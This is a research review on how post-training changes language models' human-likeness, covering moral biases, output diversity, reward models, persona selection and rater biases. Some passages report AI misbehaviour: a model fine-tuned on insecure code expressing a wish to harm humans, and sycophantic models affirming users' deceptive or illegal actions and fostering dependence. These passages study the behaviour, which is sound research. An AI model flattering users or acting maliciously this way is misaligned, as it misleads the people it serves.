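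The results for one-shot games seem to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training reduced human-likeness in economic games as well. Psych-201 even includes the study from which Shapira and colleagues took their one-shot games. The difference may arise because the two papers used different measures. Shapira and colleagues used correlation, which is high when a model predicts more cooperation in the games where people cooperate more, even if its probabilities are too extreme. Psych-201 used negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalizes extreme probabilities when they are wrong. Psych-201 also gives the model a participant's earlier choices, even when each game is new, whereas Shapira and colleagues presented each one-shot game alone. A post-trained model could therefore predict which games lead to more cooperation and still be poor at predicting a particular person's next move.

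### When feedback made GPT-3 more human-like

An earlier paper, *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024), suggested the opposite. It tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (the original, one trained on instructions, and one trained with RLHF) on subject–verb agreement, whether sentences sound acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events. The RLHF version was the most human-like, even in its mistakes, and it tended to be uncertain where people disagreed.

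A later article by the same researchers, *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025), describes the agreement task in more detail. The researchers gave the original and RLHF versions of the model sentence openings such as "The dog with the cats" and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". People often choose the wrong verb here because the plural "cats" comes just before it. With RLHF, the model's accuracy on sentences of this type fell from 97% to 28%, but its pattern of accuracy across nine types of sentence became more like people's, with the correlation rising from −0.04 to 0.86.

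The study tested only nine sentence types, and Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also rescaled each set of scores so that the easiest type counted as 1 and the hardest as 0. The correlation therefore shows that people and the RLHF model did worse on the same sentence types, but not that they made mistakes equally often. An accuracy of 28% is well below what guessing would give. The prompt may also have put the original model at a disadvantage, since it copied the instructions given to people and a base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The researchers write that RLHF is "seemingly" the main difference between the two versions, so other changes that OpenAI made could have contributed.

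This result and the one from Psych-201 can both be true. Psych-201 includes many language tasks and shows some of its largest losses on them, so we can't reconcile the results by saying that feedback helps with language and hurts elsewhere. But the particular tasks differ, since Psych-201 covers word associations, implied meanings and much else besides grammar. The measures also differ. The 0.86 describes a pattern across nine averages, while Psych-201 scores the probability of each individual response, and a model can have the right pattern of difficulty but still give poor probabilities.

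The generation of the models probably matters most. GPT-3 is several generations old, and the gap between base models and assistants in Psych-201 was almost zero as recently as Qwen2. Early post-training may have reduced human-likeness only slightly, and may have improved it on some tasks. Psych-201 is a much better guide to current models because it covers far more tasks and compares each assistant with a known base model.

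### Writing that moves away from human text

Post-training also makes a model's writing less like human text. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the openings of human texts, including news articles, college essays and short fiction. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original, and removed base-model text that had broken down.

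The study measured closeness to human writing by comparing continuations with a large collection of public text from before 2023. For each word in a continuation, it found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the collection, then averaged the lengths of these runs. The average was highest for human continuations, lower for those from base models and lowest for those from post-trained models. The order was the same for every kind of text, though the drop was smaller for opinion pieces. A model can also score highly by reciting memorised text, so a high score isn't always a sign of natural writing.

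Programs that detect AI-written text found a much bigger difference. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Their makers presumably design these programs to catch the assistants people actually use, so the figures may exaggerate how much less human post-trained text is than base-model text. They still show that post-training leaves a recognisable style.

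Base models also write differently from people. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) measured 24 features of style in 13 base and post-trained models. Every model differed from human text by more than 10% on at least 15 of the features, and post-training did not reduce that number. On average, the models began sentences with "However" more than four times as often as people do. Some differences were very large. For example, the post-trained version of OLMo put headings in nearly every text it wrote.

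Post-training can also remove a habit. In a small test reported in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B each wrote ten essays. The base version used four em dashes and 28 formatting features such as headings, while the tuned version used no em dashes and five formatting features. Four em dashes are weak evidence about em dashes in general, but the same model family can gain or lose a habit depending on how its developer trains it. We can't infer from a change in style whether a model's social judgements have changed too.

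### Moral biases stronger than people's

The studies of prediction and style mostly describe post-training as removing human features, but in moral dilemmas, post-trained models show one human bias more strongly than people do. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested people and models on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The first of its four studies compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample.

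People tend to judge harm they cause by acting as worse than harm they allow by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people and usually recommended doing nothing. Their answers were also more altruistic than people's in problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

The two tendencies could reinforce each other. In dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. For example, if someone has a job they hate but that helps many people, a model asked "Do you stay?" will almost always say yes, but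 asked "Do you quit?" it will say yes or no about equally often.

Cheung and colleagues also found that the models were biased towards answering "no", a bias that people barely have. The models' advice could therefore change when a question was reversed. A model might say no when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and no again when asked whether to stay. 404 Media reports that on dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, people's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points between such wordings, while the four models' shifts ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

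The researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version tuned as a chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that efforts to align the model for chatbot use had "induced" the biases. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), says more cautiously that they "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications". The cautious wording is better because the comparison covers one family of models and doesn't separate the effects of imitating example answers from those of training on human preferences.

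Newer models still have trouble with yes-or-no questions, but in different ways. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. A model that keeps answering "no" might be biased toward the word itself, its position among the answers, or rejecting a proposal. Huang separated these biases by reversing the question, changing the order of the answers, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

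Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias towards "no" of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Of this, 0.70 came from the word "no" itself and 0.21 from a preference for the answer printed last. It had no measurable preference for rejecting proposals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased in the ordinary test, but testing it with neutral labels revealed a preference of 0.42 for approving whatever the question proposed. Every model showed at least one such bias in every setting, though all the biases were small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning.

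The decisions the models stated in their own words largely agreed with their ratings on numerical scales. Much of the yes–no bias therefore seems to come from the form of the answer rather than from a moral outlook. Huang did not test base models, so we can't tell from this experiment whether post-training produced these biases.

Models can also share people's preferences but hold them more rigidly. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) asked older models whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Like people, the models generally favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their decisions tended to be more uncompromising. This study had no base models for comparison either, so it cannot show which stage of training caused the exaggeration.

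### Training a model to be more like people

Post-training can weaken a human pattern, preserve it or exaggerate it. In the matched models that Hu and colleagues compared, instruction training reduced negative writing about "they" but left the preference for "we" about as strong as before. Training Llama 3.1 as a chatbot gave it a stronger omission bias than people have. We can't predict from a single average, such as d = 0.11, how post-training will affect a particular pattern.

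The results also depend on what the training is for. Developers train assistants to be helpful and correct, and people in experiments are often neither. Centaur's developers instead further trained a Llama model on the experiments in Psych-101 to predict what participants did. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks from Psych-201 that were not in its training data, its human-likeness was higher by d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This gain is about twice the average loss from reasoning training, though it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5.

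Centaur shows that further training can make a model more like people, even on new tasks. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the format, since the new tasks were also transcripts of psychology experiments with responses marked the same way. Centaur's lack of strong biases in Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas suggests that it learned something about human choices too. Binz and colleagues leave it to future work to find a training method that keeps this resemblance in a model that is also a useful assistant.

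## Do the patterns come from pretraining or from later training?

Cheung and colleagues found a strong omission bias in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in its base model. This difference shows that post-training changed the behaviour. Post-training may have added the bias, or it may have brought out a tendency that the base model had already learned but the test didn't reveal. A moral dilemma could open many documents by many kinds of author, so a base model's answers reflect a mixture of them. Post-training narrows that mixture to one kind of author, who may already have had the bias.

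Comparing assistants from different developers is even less informative, because they differ in pretraining text, example answers, ratings and size all at once. They also differ by chance, since training involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples.

To separate the effects of pretraining and later training, researchers have to change one part of the training and keep the rest fixed. They can only do this with models whose developers publish the intermediate versions, so most of the experiments use small open models, typically with 2 to 11 billion parameters. Researchers also tend to train them with LoRA, a low-compute method that adds a small set of parameters and trains only those. Commercial developers use far more post-training data, which could change a model more than these experiments suggest.

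### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, introduced a method they call cross-tuning. They started with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two collections of instructions with example answers: Tulu-2, which OLMo's developers had used, and Flan, which T5's had used. They trained each base model on each collection three times, changing only the random seed between runs, which made twelve models. Models trained on the same collection should share a bias if the example answers create it, while models with the same base should share it if pretraining does.

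They tested the models for 32 biases known from psychology, including in-group bias, stereotyping and the bandwagon effect. Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. In one version of the anchoring test, a manager must decide what share of some resource to allocate. The other version adds an earlier question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers is converted to a score from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model shifted in the direction people usually do.

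A model's 32 scores together make up its "bias vector", which works like a set of coordinates, so models with similar biases lie close together. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by base model, then by instruction data, and measured which grouping fitted better. Their main measure, the silhouette score, is calculated for each model as

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the model's average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to those in the other group. The average over all models is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when the grouping means nothing.

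| Models grouped | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping by base model gave a score of 0.104, which is low but nearly four times the score for grouping by instruction data. Only the base-model grouping did reliably better than chance. Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with about 4% for models with the same instruction data. When Itzhak and colleagues used finer scores, one for each scenario, the gap narrowed to 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data, and the instruction data also had a detectable effect.

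OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, so this experiment can't show which difference matters. Itzhak and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on six versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are the same size and similar in design. Other researchers had trained these versions without LoRA. Grouping the models by base model again worked better, with a score of 0.096 against 0.014. Six models is a small sample, but the result makes architecture a less likely explanation.

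The experiment says much less about social biases in particular. These are the scores for in-group bias:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo trained on Tulu-2 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| OLMo trained on Flan | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| T5 trained on Flan | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| T5 trained on Tulu-2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

T5 trained on Flan showed strong group favouritism in one run and none in the other two, although only the random seed differed, so in-group bias measured in a single run may be due to chance. On average, each base model favoured its own group more after training on the other model's data, which neither hypothesis predicts. The bandwagon effect was also unstable, scoring 0.02, 0.27 and −0.02 across three runs of OLMo trained on Tulu-2. Average stereotyping scores were all too close to zero to count as a bias. The finding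 that biases follow the base model therefore holds for the overall pattern of 32 scores, but we can't assume it holds for group favouritism.

### What reward models inherit

Cross-tuning changed only the example answers, so it can't show the effect of human ratings. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, each built on Llama or Gemma, to trace where reward models get their leanings. They had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the 54 prompts asked about the greatest thing and half about the worst.

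They then looked at two classes of words that psychologists had compiled. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. As answers to "the greatest thing", the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For "the worst thing", the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43). Communion words still outnumbered agency words in the Llama-based models' ten top-scoring answers, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

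The developers' choice of preference data doesn't explain the split. When one developer trained reward models on Gemma and Llama with the same preference data, the Gemma version still scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored "Freedom" higher. Christian and colleagues also found the split in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to these words, both before and after instruction training, so the difference was present before anyone had rated an answer.

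The formula for RLHF offers another way to compare the two families. Rearranged, it gives the reward that would turn one model into another:

r(x,y) = β × log[tuned(y|x) / base(y|x)] + constant

Any two models can take the places of "base" and "tuned", so Christian and colleagues could work out what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw ratio is large for many junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

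score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability Gemma gives a token and q is the probability Llama gives it. On the "greatest thing ever" question, with the two small models, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size. Few other results in this area clearly extend beyond small models.

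Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the small Llama and Gemma models, with identical data and settings, to find out how much preference data it takes to remove the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source, the gap shrank as the data increased, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely overcome it. But reward models built on Qwen, which leaned even more towards communion than Gemma's, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's language abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

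The base model can therefore influence an assistant through base(y|x) in the formula for the tuned model, and also through r(x,y) if the reward model comes from the same family. In that case, weakening the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point would not remove all of the base model's leanings. However, all this evidence concerns one-word answers, and a model that rates "freedom" highly won't necessarily give self-interested advice.

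### Honesty and kindness during training

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, tracked a more recognisable social behaviour, balancing honesty with kindness, through training. In their task, which comes from a study of people, someone has baked a cake, written a poem or given a presentation and asks another person's opinion of it. That person's real opinion is between one and five stars, and the model picks their reply from eight phrases, made up of four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to call a one-star cake something like "not amazing".

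The researchers fitted a mathematical model of polite speech to these choices. In its simplest form, a speaker is more likely to choose a phrase the higher it scores on

φ × informativeness + (1 − φ) × kindness

Informativeness measures how well the phrase lets a listener work out the real rating. Kindness is the rating the listener will infer, on average. φ ranges from 0, where the speaker cares only about kindness, to 1, where the speaker cares only about informativeness. The full version adds a speaker who also thinks about how the listener will see them, so the fitted φ describes the balance the speaker wants the listener to see. Among people, the fitted φ was 0.49 for those told to be informative, 0.37 for those told to be kind, and 0.36 for those told to be both.

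Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of preference data, using DPO or PPO (a standard algorithm for RLHF with a reward model). They tested the models at regular points in all eight runs and found the largest changes in the first quarter of training. Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama did with every combination of data and method.

The preference data also affected the weight on kindness, which was higher after training on human ratings from Anthropic that emphasise helpfulness and harmlessness than after training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset. The training method mainly affected φ. With PPO, φ ended at around 0.7 in all four runs, well above the human figures. With DPO, it came close to 1 for Qwen, while Llama stayed more balanced.

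Murthy and colleagues suggest that the choice of base model may matter more than the preference data or the method. But what they call base models had already been through their developers' instruction training, which could be the source of Qwen's preference for informing. The experiment therefore shows that such a preference can survive further feedback, but not that it came from pretraining. The runs were also short, with one pass through the data. Christian and colleagues' training runs have the same weakness, but their experiment also found the difference in the pretrained models.

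The study also compared commercial models and found that φ was about 0.2 higher in versions that reason before answering. Training for reasoning could have caused this, but the paired models differ in other ways too. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini, for example, are separate models, and outsiders don't know how their training data differ.

### Which stage makes the answers alike?

Post-trained models give less varied answers than base models. This affects social patterns as well as style, because a preference that most people share can appear in nearly all of a model's answers. Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training reduces the variety.

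Some researchers attribute the loss of variety in model output to preference optimisation. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) summarises their work. Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety compared with supervised fine-tuning. Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. Liu also found that, after post-training, every answer meant the same thing for 40 to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test. Typicality bias, which is raters' preference for familiar text, would help explain this because it leads them to reward sameness.

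Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as naming three instrumental songs for a rainy night, and collected 50 answers to each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The last column of the table shows the results after the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

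| | After SFT | After DPO | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues describe the increases in similarity after SFT as modest. But if we treat the distance from 1 as the remaining variety, DPO removed about 15% of it in the OLMo models and about a third in the Tülu models. The study also used requests already known to produce similar answers. The comparison leaves out the base models, which can't follow requests in the same format, so it shows that answers are alike by the end of SFT but not how much SFT contributed.

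Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did include a base model. They compared versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, from summarising to creative writing. The Think version learns to reason step by step, and its SFT data was about 2.3 million worked answers written by just two other models. The Instruct version answers directly, and its SFT data came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The table shows, in percentage points, how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored.

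| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think and Instruct both ended with a little over a third of their original variety, but they lost the rest at different stages. SFT on two models' answers narrowed Think so much that little was left for DPO to remove. Instruct kept more of its variety through SFT, then lost much of it in DPO. Telling Think to answer without reasoning first did not restore the variety, so the narrowing is in the trained parameters and doesn't depend on the answer's format.

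Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after Think's own SFT, so the two pipelines are not fully separate. Instruct's wider data restored some of what Think's SFT had removed, which supports the idea that narrow data caused the loss. However, Karouzos and colleagues compared existing models and did not vary the data in isolation.

This explains much of the disagreement. SFT on example answers from one or two models will have removed most of the variety already, while SFT on answers from varied sources leaves more for preference optimisation to remove. The measure also matters. In Karouzos and colleagues' Instruct version, DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, or 37%. Fortier and colleagues' figures for the same size of OLMo 3 imply about 15%. The two studies used different prompts, sampling settings and measures of similarity, so neither number is a fixed property of DPO.

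Some variety disappears because a model stops giving wrong answers, so losing variety isn't always a fault. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct programs. Questions about values have no correct answer, yet the Think version lost 78% of its variety on a set of conversations about contested topics.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, without SFT or DPO. These kept 93% of the base model's variety, so post-training doesn't have to narrow a model this much. But they solved only 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

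The training stages are also not fully separate. When a developer uses GPT-4's answers as examples for SFT, the new model learns to imitate an assistant that was already trained with RLHF. Some of what it learns may therefore reflect the preferences of people who rated another company's model.

### Planting a metaphor

Fortier and colleagues tested whether SFT creates a model's favourite answers or reveals them. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples, none about metaphors, plus 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". The 30 metaphors taught the format without mentioning any of the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The researchers then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic.

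The model still used some images much more often than others. It most often described time as a river, nostalgia as a photograph, doubt as a shadow and language as a map. On average, the most common image appeared in 39% of the answers on its topic.

Next, the researchers added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data. When it used the model's most common image for that topic, the image appeared in 48 to 92% of the answers, compared with 1 to 12% when it used the sixth most common. They also tried images from food, such as time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake, but the model did not adopt these. The test used the same request as the training, so the model could have scored a match by repeating what it had seen. Training all the parameters instead of using LoRA did not make the food images succeed.

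Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a tendency but not introduce one. However, their model did learn the sandwich metaphor when they put five to seven copies of it into the training data, which limits this conclusion. They tested this only with the topic of time, but seven copies are less than 1% of the training examples, so a model can learn a new habit without much repetition.

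Real post-training data can repeat a pattern far more often than that. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno traced a cliché in one open model's fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. So a base model's existing preferences determine the effect of a single example, but they don't limit what post-training can teach.

Fortier and colleagues also got base models to favour particular images, much like assistants do, without further training. When they gave the models the opening "Here is a metaphor about time", the models continued with varied images, from a rubber band to a worm. When they put a typical assistant phrase, "Sure! Happy to help.", before that opening, Llama 3.1 wrote about a river 87% of the time, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 wrote about a thief 85% and 76% of the time.

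This suggests that the favourites exist before post-training, but it doesn't show that they come from human writing. Recent web text contains a lot of chatbot output, so a base model may have learned from it how assistants answer such requests. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar happened with Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to settle on a favourite. In a preliminary analysis, they also found that corpus frequency alone did not predict which images the models converged on.

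The Llama base model seems to have several possible favourite metaphors for each topic, and the prompt or the training examples influence which one it uses. When prompted as an assistant, the base model favoured a bridge as its metaphor for language, but after SFT it favoured a map. When the prompt included three familiar metaphors as examples, 82% of its metaphors for time used a river, compared with 27% when the prompt included three less conventional ones.

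### Selecting a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, because predicting text requires predicting what its authors and characters will say. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. They credit several earlier writers with the idea.

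On this account, every training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt, and predict that training will make the Assistant more like that character. The reasoning resembles Bayes's rule:

P(character | answers) ∝ P(character) × P(answers | character)

The first term on the right reflects how readily the pretrained model produces such a character, and the second reflects how well the character fits the training examples. A little training should bring out a trait that fits the examples if the model already associates that trait with assistants, while an unfamiliar trait should need more training.

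The model predicts that training on a narrow behaviour will change other behaviour that goes with it in people. For example, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code without being asked, and it began to express a wish to harm humans. Marks and colleagues explain this by noting that someone who secretly plants security flaws is more likely to be malicious. The model also predicts that the effect will depend on context. When users explicitly ask for insecure code in the training prompts, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider change doesn't occur.

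A third prediction is that post-training mostly reuses what the model has already learned about people. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

On this account, an assistant would acquire social habits in related groups. If raters reward agreeable answers to questions about poems, the Assistant should become more like an agreeable person in general, and perhaps more willing to go along with a majority. Some of its social habits would then come from what pretraining text implies about agreeable people, rather than from the raters' wishes or the example answers.

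Some of the evidence has simpler explanations. A model needs more training copies of an unlikely metaphor than of a likely one to learn it, whether or not the model is choosing between characters, because the unlikely metaphor starts with a lower probability. Marks and colleagues also point to Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing "our ancestors", as if it were human, in an answer about why humans crave sugar. Pretraining could explain this, but so could later training on example answers written by people.

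Other behaviour doesn't resemble that of any character. Huang traced much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes–no bias to the word "no" itself, which is hard to describe as a personality trait. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model was trying to play a consistent character and failed. That may be right, but if every unhuman mistake can be explained this way, such mistakes can't be evidence against the theory.

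Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. They note that researchers may find it easier to recognise internal features that post-training reuses than ones it creates, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. They also leave open whether the underlying model could have goals separate from the Assistant's. A direct test for social habits would train a model to favour its own group in one game, then check whether it changes in other ways that go with favouritism in people. If only the trained behaviour changed, the account would explain little about this part of social cognition.

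## How do the habits of human raters get into a model?

One rater's judgment barely changes a model, but even a slight preference can have a large effect if enough raters share it, because RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β). Researchers have closely studied two such preferences, one for familiar text and one for agreement with the user.

### A preference for the familiar

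People tend to like things more when they have met them before, and they tend to believe text that is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore favour familiar answers over equally good unfamiliar ones, which is typicality bias. They measure an answer's familiarity by the probability a base model gives it, and write the reward as

r(x,y) = usefulness(x,y) + α × log base(y|x)

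where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the RLHF formula turns exp(α × log base(y|x) / β) into base(y|x) raised to the power α/β. The tuned model is then

tuned(y|x) ∝ base(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness(x,y)/β)

When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power affects their relative probabilities. If α is positive, the power is greater than 1, which shifts probability toward the answers that were already more probable.

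Suppose a user asks for a story about two friends who stopped speaking. In the base model's stories, the cause is a betrayal 50% of the time, a misunderstanding 30% and a move to another city 20%. If α equals β, each probability is raised to the power of 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. At a power of 5, betrayal would account for 92% of the stories. Betrayal becomes more dominant in the output than it was in the text because it was already the most common cause, even though no rater in this example prefers stories about betrayal.

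The ranking of stories can change too, because the power applies to each exact text and not to each theme. A cliché that people always tell in the same words can therefore overtake a more common story that they tell in many ways. Suppose 60% of the base model's stories are about betrayal, in 60 different wordings with a probability of 1% each, and 40% are about a misunderstanding, in ten stock wordings with a probability of 4% each. Squaring the probabilities raises the share of stories about a misunderstanding from 40% to 73%.

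To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more familiar answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models was used to measure familiarity. For each standard deviation of difference in familiarity, the odds that raters found the more familiar answer more helpful rose by 42 to 47%. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and clear writing is probably more predictable, so part of the estimate may reflect a reasonable preference for clarity.

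The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula when answers are long, because Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity as the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. If two 100-token answers have averages that differ by 0.1, with α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, using the averages multiplies the odds of the more familiar answer by about 1.8. Using the totals multiplies them by exp(57), so the model would almost never give the other answer. There is good evidence that the bias favors familiar answers, but not for how large the effect is in real training.

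In four more preference datasets, the preferred answer was again more often the more probable one, in roughly 54 to 62% of pairs versus 50% by chance, though this test did not control for correctness. GPT-4 made the choices in one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, so model raters may also favor more probable answers.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for several replies with their probabilities, a method they call verbalized sampling, can recover some of the lost variety. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is a well-known joke, but the most typical reply to a request for five is a varied list. When they asked a model directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," all three example stories opened with a woman called Elara vanishing and her side of the bed left cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were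 about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapsed during a set.

Verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. Zhang and colleagues also used a poetry task to test Tülu 3 70B at different stages of its training, scoring how much its poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 10.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO). With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30%, about two-thirds of the base model's score.

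By these figures, about 70% of the loss under direct requests happened during SFT, before any preference training. Typicality bias in this model's own preference data therefore can't explain most of the narrowing.

Human judges also found the results more varied, but the gain didn't always come from asking for probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for simply asking for five jokes, and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. For poems, the same three methods scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

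Verbalized sampling can also make simulated social behaviour more realistic. Zhang and colleagues had models play people whom a persuader asked to donate to a charity. With this method, the donations were distributed more like those of the real participants, and GPT-4.1 did as well as a smaller model trained on the original conversations.

Asking for unusual answers doesn't always work. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) told Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write a story that it would give a probability below 10%. The result was less predictable than an ordinary story in only 11 of 29 pairs. They asked for one story at a time, not a list, and Zhang and colleagues found that their own method helps larger models more.

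Further training can also restore variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, gave survey questions to four small instruction-tuned models. For three of them, two answers from the same model to the same question typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two people. After enough training on real survey responses, the ratio was close to 1 for all four.

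### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and endorse their beliefs. People flatter one another too, but models do it more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared how 11 models and people responded to accounts of what someone had done. The models affirmed the person's actions 49% more often than people did, even when the accounts involved deception or illegality. The Decoder reports that the human rate was 39% and that the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher. The 49% is therefore probably a difference in percentage points, which would mean the models affirmed the person's actions more than twice as often as people did.

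In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. According to the study's 2025 preprint, it also increased their trust in the model, which gives developers an incentive to keep the flattery. If a developer trains on users' approval, the users who trust the model more because it flatters them are also its raters.

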